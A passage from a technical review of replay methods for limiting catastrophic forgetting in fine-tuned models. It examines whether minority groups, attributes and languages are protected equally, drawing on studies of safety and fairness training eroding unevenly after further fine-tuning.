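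As long as a bin remains eligible for replay, neglect should be temporary, because the bin gets more replay as its damage rises. In the 2024 version, Bai and colleagues tested a variant that froze the damage estimates after the first round. It did worse, which suggests that damage rates change during fine-tuning and that tracking them is useful.

The correction can be slow, because the counters never discard old results and the program draws few examples from a bin with a low estimated damage rate. For example, a bin might hold 1% of the data and have a damage rate of 5% for ten rounds, while the average over all the data is 10%. The program draws about one example from it every two rounds. If the bin's damage rate then jumps to 50%, the estimate is 9% after one more round, 26% after four and 34% after six, assuming average luck.

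Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, replayed language models' earlier attempts at multi-step tasks and found that the priorities became outdated. The models changed so quickly that attempts with high priorities kept dominating the replay long after they had stopped being useful. Ordinary prioritised replay consistently made results worse. When Ma and colleagues reduced each priority exponentially with age, their method beat training without replay, for example by 46% on a search task.

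Engineers using mix-cd could halve the old counts after every round. In the example above, the estimate would then reach 28% after one round and 47% after two. But an estimate based on recent draws is also noisier. If a bin gets one draw per round, halving leaves the equivalent of only two examples to base the estimate on. Discounting old counts is therefore safest for large bins, and small bins would also need smoothing or a minimum number of draws.

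### Small groups inside larger bins

None of these repairs helps a group that has no bin of its own. Suppose 2% of a bin's examples come from a minority with a damage rate of 60%, and the rest have a damage rate of 5%. The whole bin's damage rate is then 6.1%. If the average over all the data is 10%, the bin gets 0.61 times its uniform share, and so does the minority inside it. With its own bin, the minority would get about six times its uniform share.

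Self-correction barely works here, because a rise in the minority's damage rate from 60% to 100% would raise the bin's rate only from 6.1% to 6.9%. Telling 6.1% apart from 5% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,900 draws from this bin. Searching for individual damaged examples, as the compute-intensive mix-cd-exact does, would work much better. The minority accounts for 20% of the bin's damaged examples, so it would supply 20% of the bin's replay instead of 2%.

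Medical researchers call unrecognised subsets like this hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of the images. The subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart visually, or to involve misleading cues. The study measured finished models, so it shows that large gaps can go unnoticed within ordinary categories, but not that fine-tuning or replay causes them.

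One remedy is to let an algorithm look for the groups, much as Bai and colleagues did when they clustered data into bins. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested this on classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. Their algorithm sorted images into 15 groups by their visual features and the classifier's predictions. On chest X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were at around 90%. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex produced no group with accuracy that low. On skin lesions, the algorithm found a group of 738 images, 17 of them malignant, on which the classifier had only 5% accuracy.

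However, the groups it found in the chest X-rays didn't match the patients' sex, age or ethnicity. Clustered bins may therefore direct replay to groups nobody had thought of and still miss a demographic group someone cares about. Bissoto and colleagues recommend checking a model against both discovered and demographic groups, and using both seems sensible for bins too.

### Combined attributes

Finer bins expose more hidden groups but leave fewer draws per bin. MNLI's three labels and five genres make 15 bins, and adding five loss bands would make 75. With 100 replayed examples per round, each bin would then get little more than one draw on average. Mix-cd's revised version gives formulas for a shortcut called factoring, which estimates the effect of each attribute separately and multiplies the results. Factoring needs 13 estimates instead of 75, but it assumes that the attributes affect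 damage independently.

The assumption can fail for people or texts that combine two attributes. Suppose 10% of the data is written in dialect, 10% is about medicine, and 1% is both. The damage rate is 60% in that overlap and 10% everywhere else. A tenth of the dialect texts are in the overlap, so the damage rate for all dialect texts is 15%, or 1.5 times the rate for other texts. The same is true of medical texts. Factoring multiplies the two ratios, so it estimates that the damage rate for dialect texts about medicine is 2.25 times the rate for texts with neither attribute, when it is actually 6 times.

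Out of 1,000 replayed examples, about 20 would come from the overlap, which is more than the 10 under uniform replay but far fewer than the 57 with accurate rates. Some of the shortfall goes to dialect texts on other subjects and to medical texts in standard language, which get 1.36 times their uniform share even though they are no more damaged than the majority.

Differences in damage can also cancel out completely. Suppose two attributes split the data into four equal groups, and damage is 40% for examples with both attributes or neither and zero for examples with exactly one. Every single-attribute rate is then 20%, so factored mix-cd would behave just like uniform replay. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) describes the same pattern in classifiers that give equal results for men and women, and for black and white people, but very different results for a combination such as black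 women. It also explains that checking every conceivable group doesn't solve the problem, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

Engineers could compromise by using factoring for most combinations and giving separate bins to the few they have reason to worry about. The dialect texts about medicine would then need only one extra estimate, but because their share is 1%, they would also need protection from dropping out.

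### Whether protecting one group costs another

When the number of replayed examples is fixed, more replay for one group means less for others. If a group makes up 1% of the data, tripling its replay takes only another 2% of the replayed examples. Tripling the replay of 30 such groups would take 90% of them and leave the other 70% of the data with a seventh of what it would get under uniform sampling.

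Accuracy need not change in proportion to the number of replayed examples, because replay does little for examples the model hasn't forgotten. In the 2024 version, mix-cd needed half as many replayed examples as uniform replay to preserve the same accuracy on MNLI, but 90% as many on ImageNet. Where mix-cd needs far fewer examples, engineers could add some back to guarantee small groups a minimum number.

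Replaying classes equally also doesn't protect them equally. Tamajo and colleagues trained image classifiers on new classes in several steps, replaying the same number of stored examples from each old class. The classifiers still forgot some classes far more than others at every step. In 12% of the steps, the classifier forgot much of the worst-affected class while its accuracy on the least-affected one rose slightly above its original level.

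The best predictor of which classes suffered was how much the effect of a class's stored examples on the model's last layer would have differed from that of its full data. When a few examples represent a class badly, replaying them protects it less. Mix-cd can keep drawing new examples from the full old data, which should help, but a small group that supplies three examples in a round could face a similar problem. A replay ratio above one therefore suggests better protection but doesn't guarantee it.

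The model's capacity also sets a limit. Marek and colleagues compared two models learning Spanish. The one that had to lose some of its English had 6 million parameters and had already seen 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. The other, which had spare capacity, had seen only 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, or roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million. During fine-tuning, they protected the models' English by penalising changes in the predictions on replayed text.

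In a related experiment, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models until they reached a set level of Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, all of them reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, models that were small or had been trained for a very long time failed to reach it. Among models that had started with the same loss on their original data, the larger ones forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting far more than extra size did.

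So in a nearly full model, protecting one group better probably means protecting another group less or learning the new task less well. This could matter outside the laboratory, because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Rare knowledge may be especially likely to be lost. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, models with limited capacity tend to favour general patterns over specific details, and rare facts give only sparse and erratic training signals. That account is mainly about a model's original training, though. Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million parameters and measured the loss on English as a whole, so it remains unknown which parts of their English the nearly full models lost.

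## Replay on Demand and other schemes that rank single examples

A scheme that scores every old example separately doesn't need a bin for each group. Thede and colleagues tested one such scheme, Replay on Demand, and compared the damage across 14 sources of old data. Their results are the fullest evidence so far that replay aimed at damage makes forgetting more even.

### How Replay on Demand chooses examples

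Each old example gets the score

score = current loss − base-model loss

The score is the increase in a text's loss, so a text whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.6 scores 0.6, and one whose loss hasn't changed scores zero. Under Mix-cd, an example can't count as damaged if the base model already got it wrong. With this score, a text the base model already predicted poorly can still count as damaged, because its loss can rise further, for example from 4.0 to 5.0.

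New examples are scored similarly, by subtracting their loss under a specialist model from their current loss. Thede and colleagues trained the specialist on the new data alone until it stopped improving. The difference estimates how much the model being trained still has to learn from each example. At each training step, the program draws and scores 2,048 candidates, about half of them old, then trains the model on the 1,024 with the highest scores, whether old or new.

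Engineers therefore don't choose a mix ratio. At the start every old example scores zero, so training consists mostly of new data. As the model learns, the scores of new examples fall and those of forgotten old examples rise. By the end of training, replay made up 19% to 32% of each batch, depending on the model and the new data. The lowest score that gets into a batch is the cut-off. If it is 0.5, an old example whose loss has risen by 0.4 is not replayed at that step.

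Replay on Demand is less likely than mix-cd to miss a small group. A group with 0.1% of the old data would supply about one candidate per step, or nearly 3,000 over a run. The program scores each one afresh, so an unlucky early draw can't exclude the group.

However, each "single example" is a block of 4,096 tokens. Thede and colleagues built these blocks by joining documents from the same source, and scored each block by its average loss. If a block contains a 200-token post in a rare dialect and the loss on that post rises by 1.0, the block's score rises by only 0.05. Short texts from a small group would therefore get little replay unless the loss also rose on the text around them.

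Scoring two candidates for every one used also increases training computation by about two-thirds, not counting the specialist model. Thede and colleagues gave the competing methods equal numbers of training tokens but not equal computation. However, when they trained models with fixed replay for up to 2.27 times as long, Replay on Demand still matched or beat their trade-off between learning and forgetting. They also found that a larger model could reuse the batches chosen for a smaller one, which avoids scoring at the larger scale.

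### Forgetting across 14 sources

Thede and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on about 12 billion tokens per run. The new data was either legal or German text. The old data came from Nemotron's pre-training and covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, several languages, and code. Qwen's original training data isn't public, so the researchers substituted Nemotron's.

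The table gives the results for Nemotron on German. Forgetting is the average rise in loss on held-out old data, and fixed replay draws uniformly from the old data at a constant mix ratio.

| | Replay share | Loss on German | Forgetting | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 1 |
| Fixed replay | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 0.93 |
| Fixed replay | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 0.78 |
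| Replay on Demand | 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 0.39 |

Thede and colleagues got the slope by plotting each source's forgetting after replay against its forgetting without replay and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1 means replay lowered forgetting by about the same amount for every source, so the gaps between sources remained. A slope of 0 means a source's remaining forgetting no longer depended on how much of it the model forgot without replay.

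The slope can fall even if replay does not shift protection towards vulnerable sources. For example, if replay halved the forgetting of every source, the slope would be 0.5. A uniform reduction is unlikely to explain the result here, because average forgetting was almost the same with Replay on Demand as with 32% fixed replay, but the slope was half as large.

To illustrate such a difference in slope, suppose two sources are the same size and both kinds of replay reduce their average forgetting to 0.075.

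| | No replay | Replay with slope 0.78 | Replay with slope 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable source | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vulnerable source | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

With the flatter slope, the vulnerable source loses a third less than with the steeper one, and the stable source returns to its base-model performance instead of improving on it. The vulnerable source does worse than the stable one in both cases, as it will whenever the slope is positive.

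Replay on Demand achieved the flatter slope by replaying vulnerable sources more. In the German run with Nemotron, how much a source was forgotten without replay correlated at 0.88 with how much it was replayed relative to its share of the old data. The most vulnerable sources got up to 2.1 times their uniform share, while well-retained ones such as mathematics textbooks got less than theirs.

The slope was lower than under fixed replay in all five combinations of model and new data. With German text, it was 0.15 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, compared with 0.50 and 0.41 for the two levels of fixed replay. The correlation between vulnerability and replay was always positive but varied widely, and was weakest, at 0.20, when the 9-billion-parameter Qwen learned legal text.

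A single multilingual source accounts for that weak result. Without it, the correlation across the other 13 sources is 0.69. Leaving it out also raises the slopes under fixed replay from 0.13 and 0.07 to 0.74 and 0.65, and the slope under Replay on Demand from −0.01 to 0.23. Most likely, this source was badly damaged without replay but recovered with even a little of it. Replay on Demand responds to current damage, so it would not have kept targeting a source that had recovered. Still, the correlation is a rough measure, since one source out of 14 can change it this much.

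### From sources to small groups

Thede and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same random seed, and warn against reading much into small differences. The difference in slopes is large and recurs across models and kinds of new text, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all five settings used the same collection of old data, so they don't show whether the pattern would hold for other sources.

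The sources are also collections of text, not groups of people, and the ones that benefited most probably weren't small. In the German run, the most heavily replayed sources were what Thede and colleagues call "web-scale" knowledge categories. Text representing a dialect or an ethnic group could be spread thinly across several sources, so a source's average loss would reveal little about that group or dialect.

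Large damage to a small source can have little effect on the headline forgetting figure, because the figure weights each source by its share of the old data. Thede and colleagues count any improvement as zero, which at least stops gains in one source from cancelling losses in another. The slope is better evidence about small sources because it counts each source as one point, whatever its size.

Thede and colleagues also tested the parts of the scheme separately. With the replay share fixed, replaying the highest-scoring old examples instead of random ones barely changed the average trade-off between learning and forgetting. Selecting the new examples by score as well improved learning. Ranking old and new examples together improved learning further and substantially reduced forgetting, even though the average replay share stayed the same.

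The first of those comparisons best isolates the effect of prioritised replay, since it changes only which old examples the model sees. The researchers described its effect on average results, but not on the slope across sources. Choosing old examples by damage might have made forgetting more even across sources without changing the average, or the flatter slopes might have come mainly from when replay happened and how new data was chosen.

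Replay on Demand compares less favourably with fixed replay on Qwen's test scores than on its losses. When the 9-billion-parameter model learned German, Replay on Demand used about as much replay as the 17% fixed mixture, and forgetting, measured by loss, was lower (0.028 against 0.035). But the model's accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 points across four areas of ability, compared with 5.2 points under fixed replay. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling by 10.7 points under Replay on Demand and 9.0 under fixed replay.

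The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics, followed by the multilingual tests, many of which were translated reasoning problems. Thede and colleagues attribute the gap to the substitute data, which Qwen predicted less well than Nemotron did from the start. Most of the replay in the Qwen runs was general knowledge, so the scheme may have repaired damage visible in Nemotron's data while missing damage to Qwen's reasoning. In these runs, uniform replay protected some abilities better than damage-led replay did.

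### How the definition of damage changes the ranking

Researchers have used several other signals to decide which old examples matter most. Three invented examples show how far the signals can disagree.

| Example | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Replay on Demand ranks by the rise in loss, so it would put C first, then A, then B. Ranking by current loss would put B first. With a threshold of 2.5, the rule that mix-cd uses for translation would count only C, because A never reaches the threshold and B starts above it. If each loss is for a single word, ranking by the drop in the probability that the model gives to the right word would put A first, because that probability falls by 12 percentage points for A, 9 for C and less than 1 for B.

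Example B could be a sentence in a language the model barely knows. Different definitions of damage rank B first for replay, rank it last, or count it as undamaged, so the choice of definition determines which hard or rare text the model sees again. Replaying B first isn't necessarily better for speakers of that language, since most of B's loss was there before fine-tuning. It would teach the model something it never learned well, using replay that could have restored what the model did know.

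Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, ranked examples by their current loss, which they call surprise. They trained the language model T5-Large on 15 text-classification and question-answering tasks in turn, and stored the examples from each task that had the highest average loss per token. Total loss favours long texts, and ranking by it gave lower accuracy.

In the main experiment, final accuracy was 72.1% with SuRe and 69.1% with an ordinary random store. But SuRe also gives every task an equal number of places in the store, and much of its advantage seems to come from that. In a later comparison with 300 stored examples, the ordinary random store reached 71.0%. Accuracy was 73.4% when each task had equal places, filled at random after training on that task, and 74.2% when those places were filled with the highest-loss examples instead. Equal places and later filling together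 added 2.4 points, and ranking by loss added less than one point.

One variant shows how a ranking might exclude whole groups. Hazard and colleagues ranked examples by the loss on the label alone, ignoring the rest of the text, and accuracy fell to 61.2%, well below the accuracy with random selection. They suspect that the most surprising classes filled the store and that some classes never entered it. This explanation is a guess, but it fits how such a ranking works. If every example of one class has a higher loss than every example of another, none of the second class is stored until all of the first has been.

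In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also trained a model on five academic subjects, one after another. The table gives the model's final perplexity on each subject. Perplexity rises with the loss, so lower is better.

| | Random replay | SuRe |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| Chemistry | 21.4 | 20.3 |
| Physical science | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| Mathematics | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 13.4 |
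| Average | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The averages are the same to one decimal place, but SuRe did worse on biology and physical science and better on the other three subjects. It did not simply favour the hardest subjects. Before any of this training, chemistry had the highest perplexity and biology the second highest, but SuRe did better on chemistry and worse on biology.

An older signal predicts damage instead of measuring damage already done. In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) temporarily updated the model on each batch of new examples alone, measured the effect on 50 stored examples and replayed the 10 whose loss rose most. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised final accuracy from 41.3% to 47.6% when the store held 100 examples per class.

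The basic version ignores earlier damage, so if example C's loss has already risen to 3.0 and the next batch would leave it there, C scores zero. Aljundi and colleagues also tried a version that compares the predicted loss with the example's lowest recorded loss, which would still give C a score of 1.0. Both versions tend to favour old data that the model could confuse with the new data. When a model was learning handwritten 9s, the researchers expected similar-looking 4s and 7s to be affected most. A group's chance of replay would then depend more on its resemblance to the new data than on its size.

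*MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) combines current loss with the time since an example's last replay. Each stored example has a memory strength that starts at 1 and decays, and the chance of replay rises as the strength falls. Replaying the example resets its strength to 1 and slows later decay. Under the default settings, the strength of the highest-loss examples initially decays about 18 times as fast as that of the lowest-loss ones. Low-loss examples also keep losing strength until they are replayed, so a low loss delays replay but doesn't rule it out.

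Lu and colleagues tested this way of choosing examples separately from their rules for when and how much to replay. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat fixed replay on all 11 tasks in a sequence. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat fixed replay on nine, raising the score on a science test from 43.2% to 55.7%, and lost by less than a point on news classification and the hardest set of maths problems. These results are encouraging, although a task is much broader than a minority group.

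All these methods favour old examples that the model finds hard or has partly forgotten. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, took the opposite approach with the new data. Their method, FLOW, uses no old data at all. It gives each new example the weight

weight = exp(−base-model loss / median base-model loss)

If A, B and C were the new data, the median base-model loss would be 2.0 and the weights would be 0.61, 0.14 and 0.37, so A would count about 4.5 times as much as B. The idea is that examples the base model already handles well won't pull it far from its starting point.

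FLOW worked well on average. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image classifier on six new sets of photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, fell from 79.0% to 36.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% with FLOW. Average accuracy on the new tasks was 86.3% with FLOW and 91.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

That drawback could mainly affect groups whose new examples have high loss under the base model, because FLOW gives those examples the least weight. Sanyal and colleagues contrast FLOW with methods that give high-loss examples more weight to protect against the worst case, and they expect those methods to cause more forgetting. An engineer who wants to teach a model a dialect it handles poorly may therefore have to accept more damage elsewhere or use replay to limit it.

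### Mislabelled and noisy examples

A high loss can also mean that the data is wrong. Suppose someone has labelled a favourable film review as negative. A good base model gives that label a low probability, so the review's loss might be 4.0. A scheme that ranks by current loss would put the review near the top and train the model towards the wrong answer. Replay on Demand would not select it as long as its loss stayed at 4.0, and mix-cd would not select it because the base model's answer didn't match the label.

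These two schemes have a different weakness. Large models can memorise individual training examples, including mistakes. If the base model had memorised the review's wrong label, its loss on the review might start at 0.5 and rise to 4.0 when fine-tuning erased the memory. Both schemes would then treat a helpful change as severe damage and try to undo it. The loss could rise in exactly the same way for a correct fact that the model had learned from only a handful of documents, so an engineer can't tell from the losses alone which of the two to replay.

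Lu and colleagues limit the influence of noisy losses in three ways. They average each example's loss over time, giving the latest value a weight of only 5%, so a one-off jump of 2.0 adds only 0.1 to the average. They also cap losses at the 95th percentile, and then apply a curve that flattens out at both ends. But a mislabelled example can have a high loss at every measurement, which averaging doesn't fix. The cap keeps such an example from dominating, though it still ranks with the hardest 5%.

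Another option is to discard suspicious examples. Hazard and colleagues describe an earlier method, InfoRS, that keeps surprising examples only if the updated model can predict their labels reasonably well. This filter should remove many labelling errors, but it could also remove correct examples from a group the model serves badly, because the model would predict those poorly too. Before relying on such a filter, engineers could have people who know the dialect or subject read a sample of the rejected examples.

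## Which groups lose most when a safety-tuned model is trained again

Replay aimed at the most-damaged data can favour a minority group only if the model has forgotten more about that group than about others. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2024) looked for such differences in safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. People often fine-tune published models again for their own purposes, which can undo some of this training. The researchers found that the loss was uneven across demographic groups. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an early model, and later studies have found partly different results.

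### Measuring forgetting by group

Ung and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one task and then on another. They paired three safety tasks with three capability tasks and tried each pair in both orders, three times each. The safety tasks were:

- ToxiGen, in which the model judges whether a statement about one of 13 groups is toxic
- BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers, in nine categories such as age and religion
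- SaFeRDialogues, in which the model has to respond gracefully after someone objects to an unsafe remark

The capability tasks were ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes-or-no questions). Ung and colleagues say they cut every dataset to 2,261 examples, but their summary lists between 2,236 and 2,242 for five of the datasets and 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues.

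They defined forgetting on the first task as

forgetting = accuracy after the first task − accuracy after both tasks

Per-group forgetting, F(g), is the same difference calculated only on examples about group g. From this they derived two further measures:

worst-group forgetting = the largest F(g) of any group

biased forgetting of group g = F(g) − forgetting over the whole task

If accuracy falls by 10 points overall and by 18 points on statements about one group, that group's biased forgetting is 8 points. The measure is negative for a group that loses less than the average.

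The table gives the forgetting of each safety task, in percentage points, after training on each capability task.

| Trained second | ToxiGen | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.87 | 43.45 | 3.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | 46.85 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | 13.52 | 4.36 |

Safety tasks trained first lost an average of 17.9 points after capability training, while capability tasks trained first lost an average of 3.8 points after safety training. The safety task lost more in all nine pairs. But some capability scores had little room to fall. The model reached only about 61% on the yes-or-no questions of CommonsenseQA 2.0, and ToxiGen training then lowered its score to 52%, just above the 50% expected from guessing.

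### The groups that lost most

In all three ToxiGen runs, the model forgot most about the group labelled "Muslim". "Jewish" and "Native American" were also among the five worst-affected groups. In the BBQ runs, age and disability status stayed among the four worst-affected categories, while religion and socio-economic status stayed among the four least affected.

The largest biased forgetting was 10.09 points, when a model trained on ToxiGen was then trained on CommonsenseQA 2.0. The average loss in that run was 38.05 points, so accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by about 48 points.

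Ung and colleagues compared the rankings of groups using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For ToxiGen, tau was 0.69 between the ARC and CommonsenseQA runs and 0.46 between the ARC and CommonsenseQA 2.0 runs. If there were no ties, 66 of the 78 possible pairs of the 13 groups were in the same order in the first comparison, and 57 were in the second. For BBQ, tau was 0.72 between the ARC and CommonsenseQA 2.0 runs.

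This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers started the second stage from the best model of the first, so any quirk of that model could appear in every ranking. They also report only three of the six possible comparisons.

The results of the two safety tasks also differ on religion. Questions about Muslims would fall under BBQ's religion category, which was among the least affected. The model may lose its ability to recognise toxic statements about a group without becoming equally prone to stereotypes about it. The ToxiGen result is itself ambiguous, because a drop in accuracy could mean that the model misses more hateful statements about Muslims or flags more harmless ones as toxic.

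### Equal numbers and unequal forgetting

Ung and colleagues balanced the answers and gave every group the same number of training examples, about 172 each in ToxiGen and 249 each in BBQ, so unequal counts in the safety data can't have caused the unequal forgetting.

The number of examples per group may still matter in other settings. A small replay store can hold too few examples of a group, and *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) attributes some uneven forgetting to vulnerable safety examples being outnumbered. The groups in Ung and colleagues' experiment may also have differed greatly in how much of Llama 2's pretraining text was about them. Statements about some groups may be subtler, be mislabelled more often, or share more vocabulary with the capability questions.

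Another possible cause is that the second task taught the model to stop choosing "can't answer". Half of the BBQ training questions leave out the information needed to answer. One describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part and asks which people use drugs, and the right answer is that one can't tell. ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer. If half the test questions were also unanswerable, a model that never chose "can't answer" could score at most 50%. The actual scores after training on ARC and CommonsenseQA were 54.6% and 51.2%, and Ung and colleagues report that the model did much worse on the unanswerable questions.

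Something similar may have happened to ToxiGen after the yes-or-no questions, when accuracy fell to 53.1%. If the model had started calling almost everything "not toxic", its accuracy on each group would depend on how many of that group's test statements were harmless. A group with 45% harmless statements would score about 10 points below one with 55%, even if the model had forgotten the same amount about both. The largest biased forgetting comes from this run, so that result is doubtful evidence about what the model forgot. But a collapse into one answer can't easily explain why the "Muslim" group also lost most after ARC and CommonsenseQA, when overall accuracy was still 84% and 87%.

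### The curvature account

Ung and colleagues suggest that the model forgets a task more easily if training on it ends in a sharp minimum, a point where small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply. Near a minimum, the rise in the first task's loss is approximately

rise in loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters during the second task, H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and ρ(H) is the largest absolute value of H's eigenvalues, which measures the curvature in the steepest direction. Forgetting can therefore be large if the minimum is sharp or if the second task moves the parameters far. Consistent with this, a higher learning rate in the second task caused more forgetting.

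Training on ToxiGen and BBQ ended in much sharper minima than training on the capability tasks. Across the first tasks, curvature explained 85% of the variation in average later forgetting. But there were only six tasks, and the researchers estimated each curvature from 50 training examples.

The same ToxiGen model lost 4 points after one capability task and 38 after another. Its curvature was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from how far, and in which direction, each task moved the parameters.

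Nor does a single curvature for the whole task explain differences between groups. For one group, the approximation needs another term:

rise in group g's loss ≈ ∇L_g · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H_g Δθ

The gradient ∇L_g shows how the group's loss responds to small parameter changes. At a minimum of the average loss, the groups' gradients cancel, but each need not be zero. Training on the second task can therefore raise one group's loss and lower another's with almost no effect on the average. Ung and colleagues didn't measure gradients or curvature for each group, so their account explains why the model forgets some tasks more than others, but not why it forgets more about Muslims.

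### Dividing the replay budget

To repair the damage, Ung and colleagues added a third stage that retrained the model on some of the safety data. A random 5% of the data nearly restored the original average, with only a small loss on the capability task. Using more data added little.

That 5% is only about 112 examples, but the third stage took more compute than that number suggests. It ran for 100 steps with 128 examples per step, so the model saw each example about 114 times. Because this was a separate stage, the result doesn't show how well 5% would work when mixed into the capability training.

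Ung and colleagues did not report recovery for each group, either in the main results or in the appendix on this experiment. The average could have recovered while the worst-affected group still lagged. A random draw of 112 examples would average 8.6 per ToxiGen group, but one group would typically get about four and another about 13.

A damage-led scheme with a bin for each group would have divided the examples differently. With forgetting as a rough stand-in for the damage rate, and with equally large groups, mix-cd's replay ratio becomes

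replay ratio = 1 + biased forgetting / average forgetting

The stand-in is imperfect because forgetting subtracts answers that changed from wrong to right, while the damage rate ignores them. In the CommonsenseQA 2.0 run, the ratio for the "Muslim" group is 1 + 10.09/38.05, or 1.27, so the group would get about 11 of the 112 examples instead of 8.6. Every group had lost so much that the scheme would not have strongly favored any one of them.

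The ratio could be higher after milder damage. No run had biased forgetting above 10.09 points, so the group's share is at most 21 examples after ARC and 30 after CommonsenseQA, and may be much lower.

The "Muslim" group in ToxiGen could even get fewer replay examples than under uniform replay if the old data covered more than one safety task. Suppose a model had learned both ToxiGen and BBQ, and training on CommonsenseQA then caused the same losses as in the separate runs. Uniform replay would draw 56 examples from each dataset, including about four on Muslims from ToxiGen. Damage-led replay would draw about 103 of the 112 examples from BBQ. Even with the largest possible biased forgetting, the "Muslim" group would get only two or three examples, despite being the worst-affected group in ToxiGen.

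### A different ranking in newer models

A larger experiment produced a different ranking of the BBQ categories. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of parameters. They compared 235 fine-tuned models with their base models on a shorter version of BBQ. Accuracy fell most for sexual orientation and nationality. Age, one of the worst-affected categories in Ung and colleagues' runs, was the least affected on questions with missing information.

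The models' starting points probably explain some of this. Ung and colleagues first trained their model on BBQ itself until it answered about 98% of the questions correctly, so accuracy could drop a lot in every category. Taraghi and colleagues started with models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions, and whose accuracy varied by category. The categories that started out fairest tended to deteriorate most. Nationality and sexual orientation had been among the fairest, and age among the least fair.

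The ceiling on damage applies here too. Damage-led replay based on these losses would favour nationality over age, even though the model treated age less fairly to begin with. It would help restore the base model's behaviour, including its existing inequalities.

The losses also depended on the model and the training method. Qwen2.5 showed no clear average change in fairness, while Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma lost accuracy. IA³, a method that only rescales some of the model's internal signals, caused no significant overall loss of fairness. Methods that add trainable material to the prompt did the most harm. Taraghi and colleagues left out 29 models that had failed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation, so their averages may understate the worst damage. An engineer can't assume that the group that lost most in one model will lose most in another.

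### Losses by language

The damage can also differ by language. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in several languages and used a separate guard model to flag unsafe answers. The share of answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but they detected no change in English.

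As with Ung and colleagues' groups, the number of training examples can't explain the gap, since each language had an equal share. The Korean rise was just as large when the researchers removed all the Korean examples, so engineers who check only the languages they trained on could miss such a rise.

However, the guard overestimated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the three training runs without knowing which model had written them. Their judgments showed rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 by the guard's measure. One of the researchers had read smaller samples and detected no rise. The share of Korean answers to harmless questions that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style. A replay scheme that relied on this guard would overestimate the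 damage to Korean.

The choice of measure matters even more for Swahili, which was not in the training data. The table shows the change in flagged answers and the fall in refusals, both in percentage points. The last two columns show how a damage-led scheme would divide its replay if it used each change as its measure of damage and its pools of old data were the same size.

| Language | Rise in flagged answers | Fall in refusals | Replay share by flagged answers | Replay share by refusals |
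|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5% | 16% |
| Korean | 12.7 | 10.3 | 69% | 31% |
| Chinese | 4.4 | 8.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Swahili | 0.3 | 9.3 | 2% | 28% |

The model refused far fewer harmful requests in Swahili after fine-tuning, but the guard flagged hardly any more of its answers. The new answers may have been too vague or confused to be dangerous, or the guard may have missed dangerous ones. The guard had performed worse in Swahili than in the other three languages when the researchers checked it against human labels.

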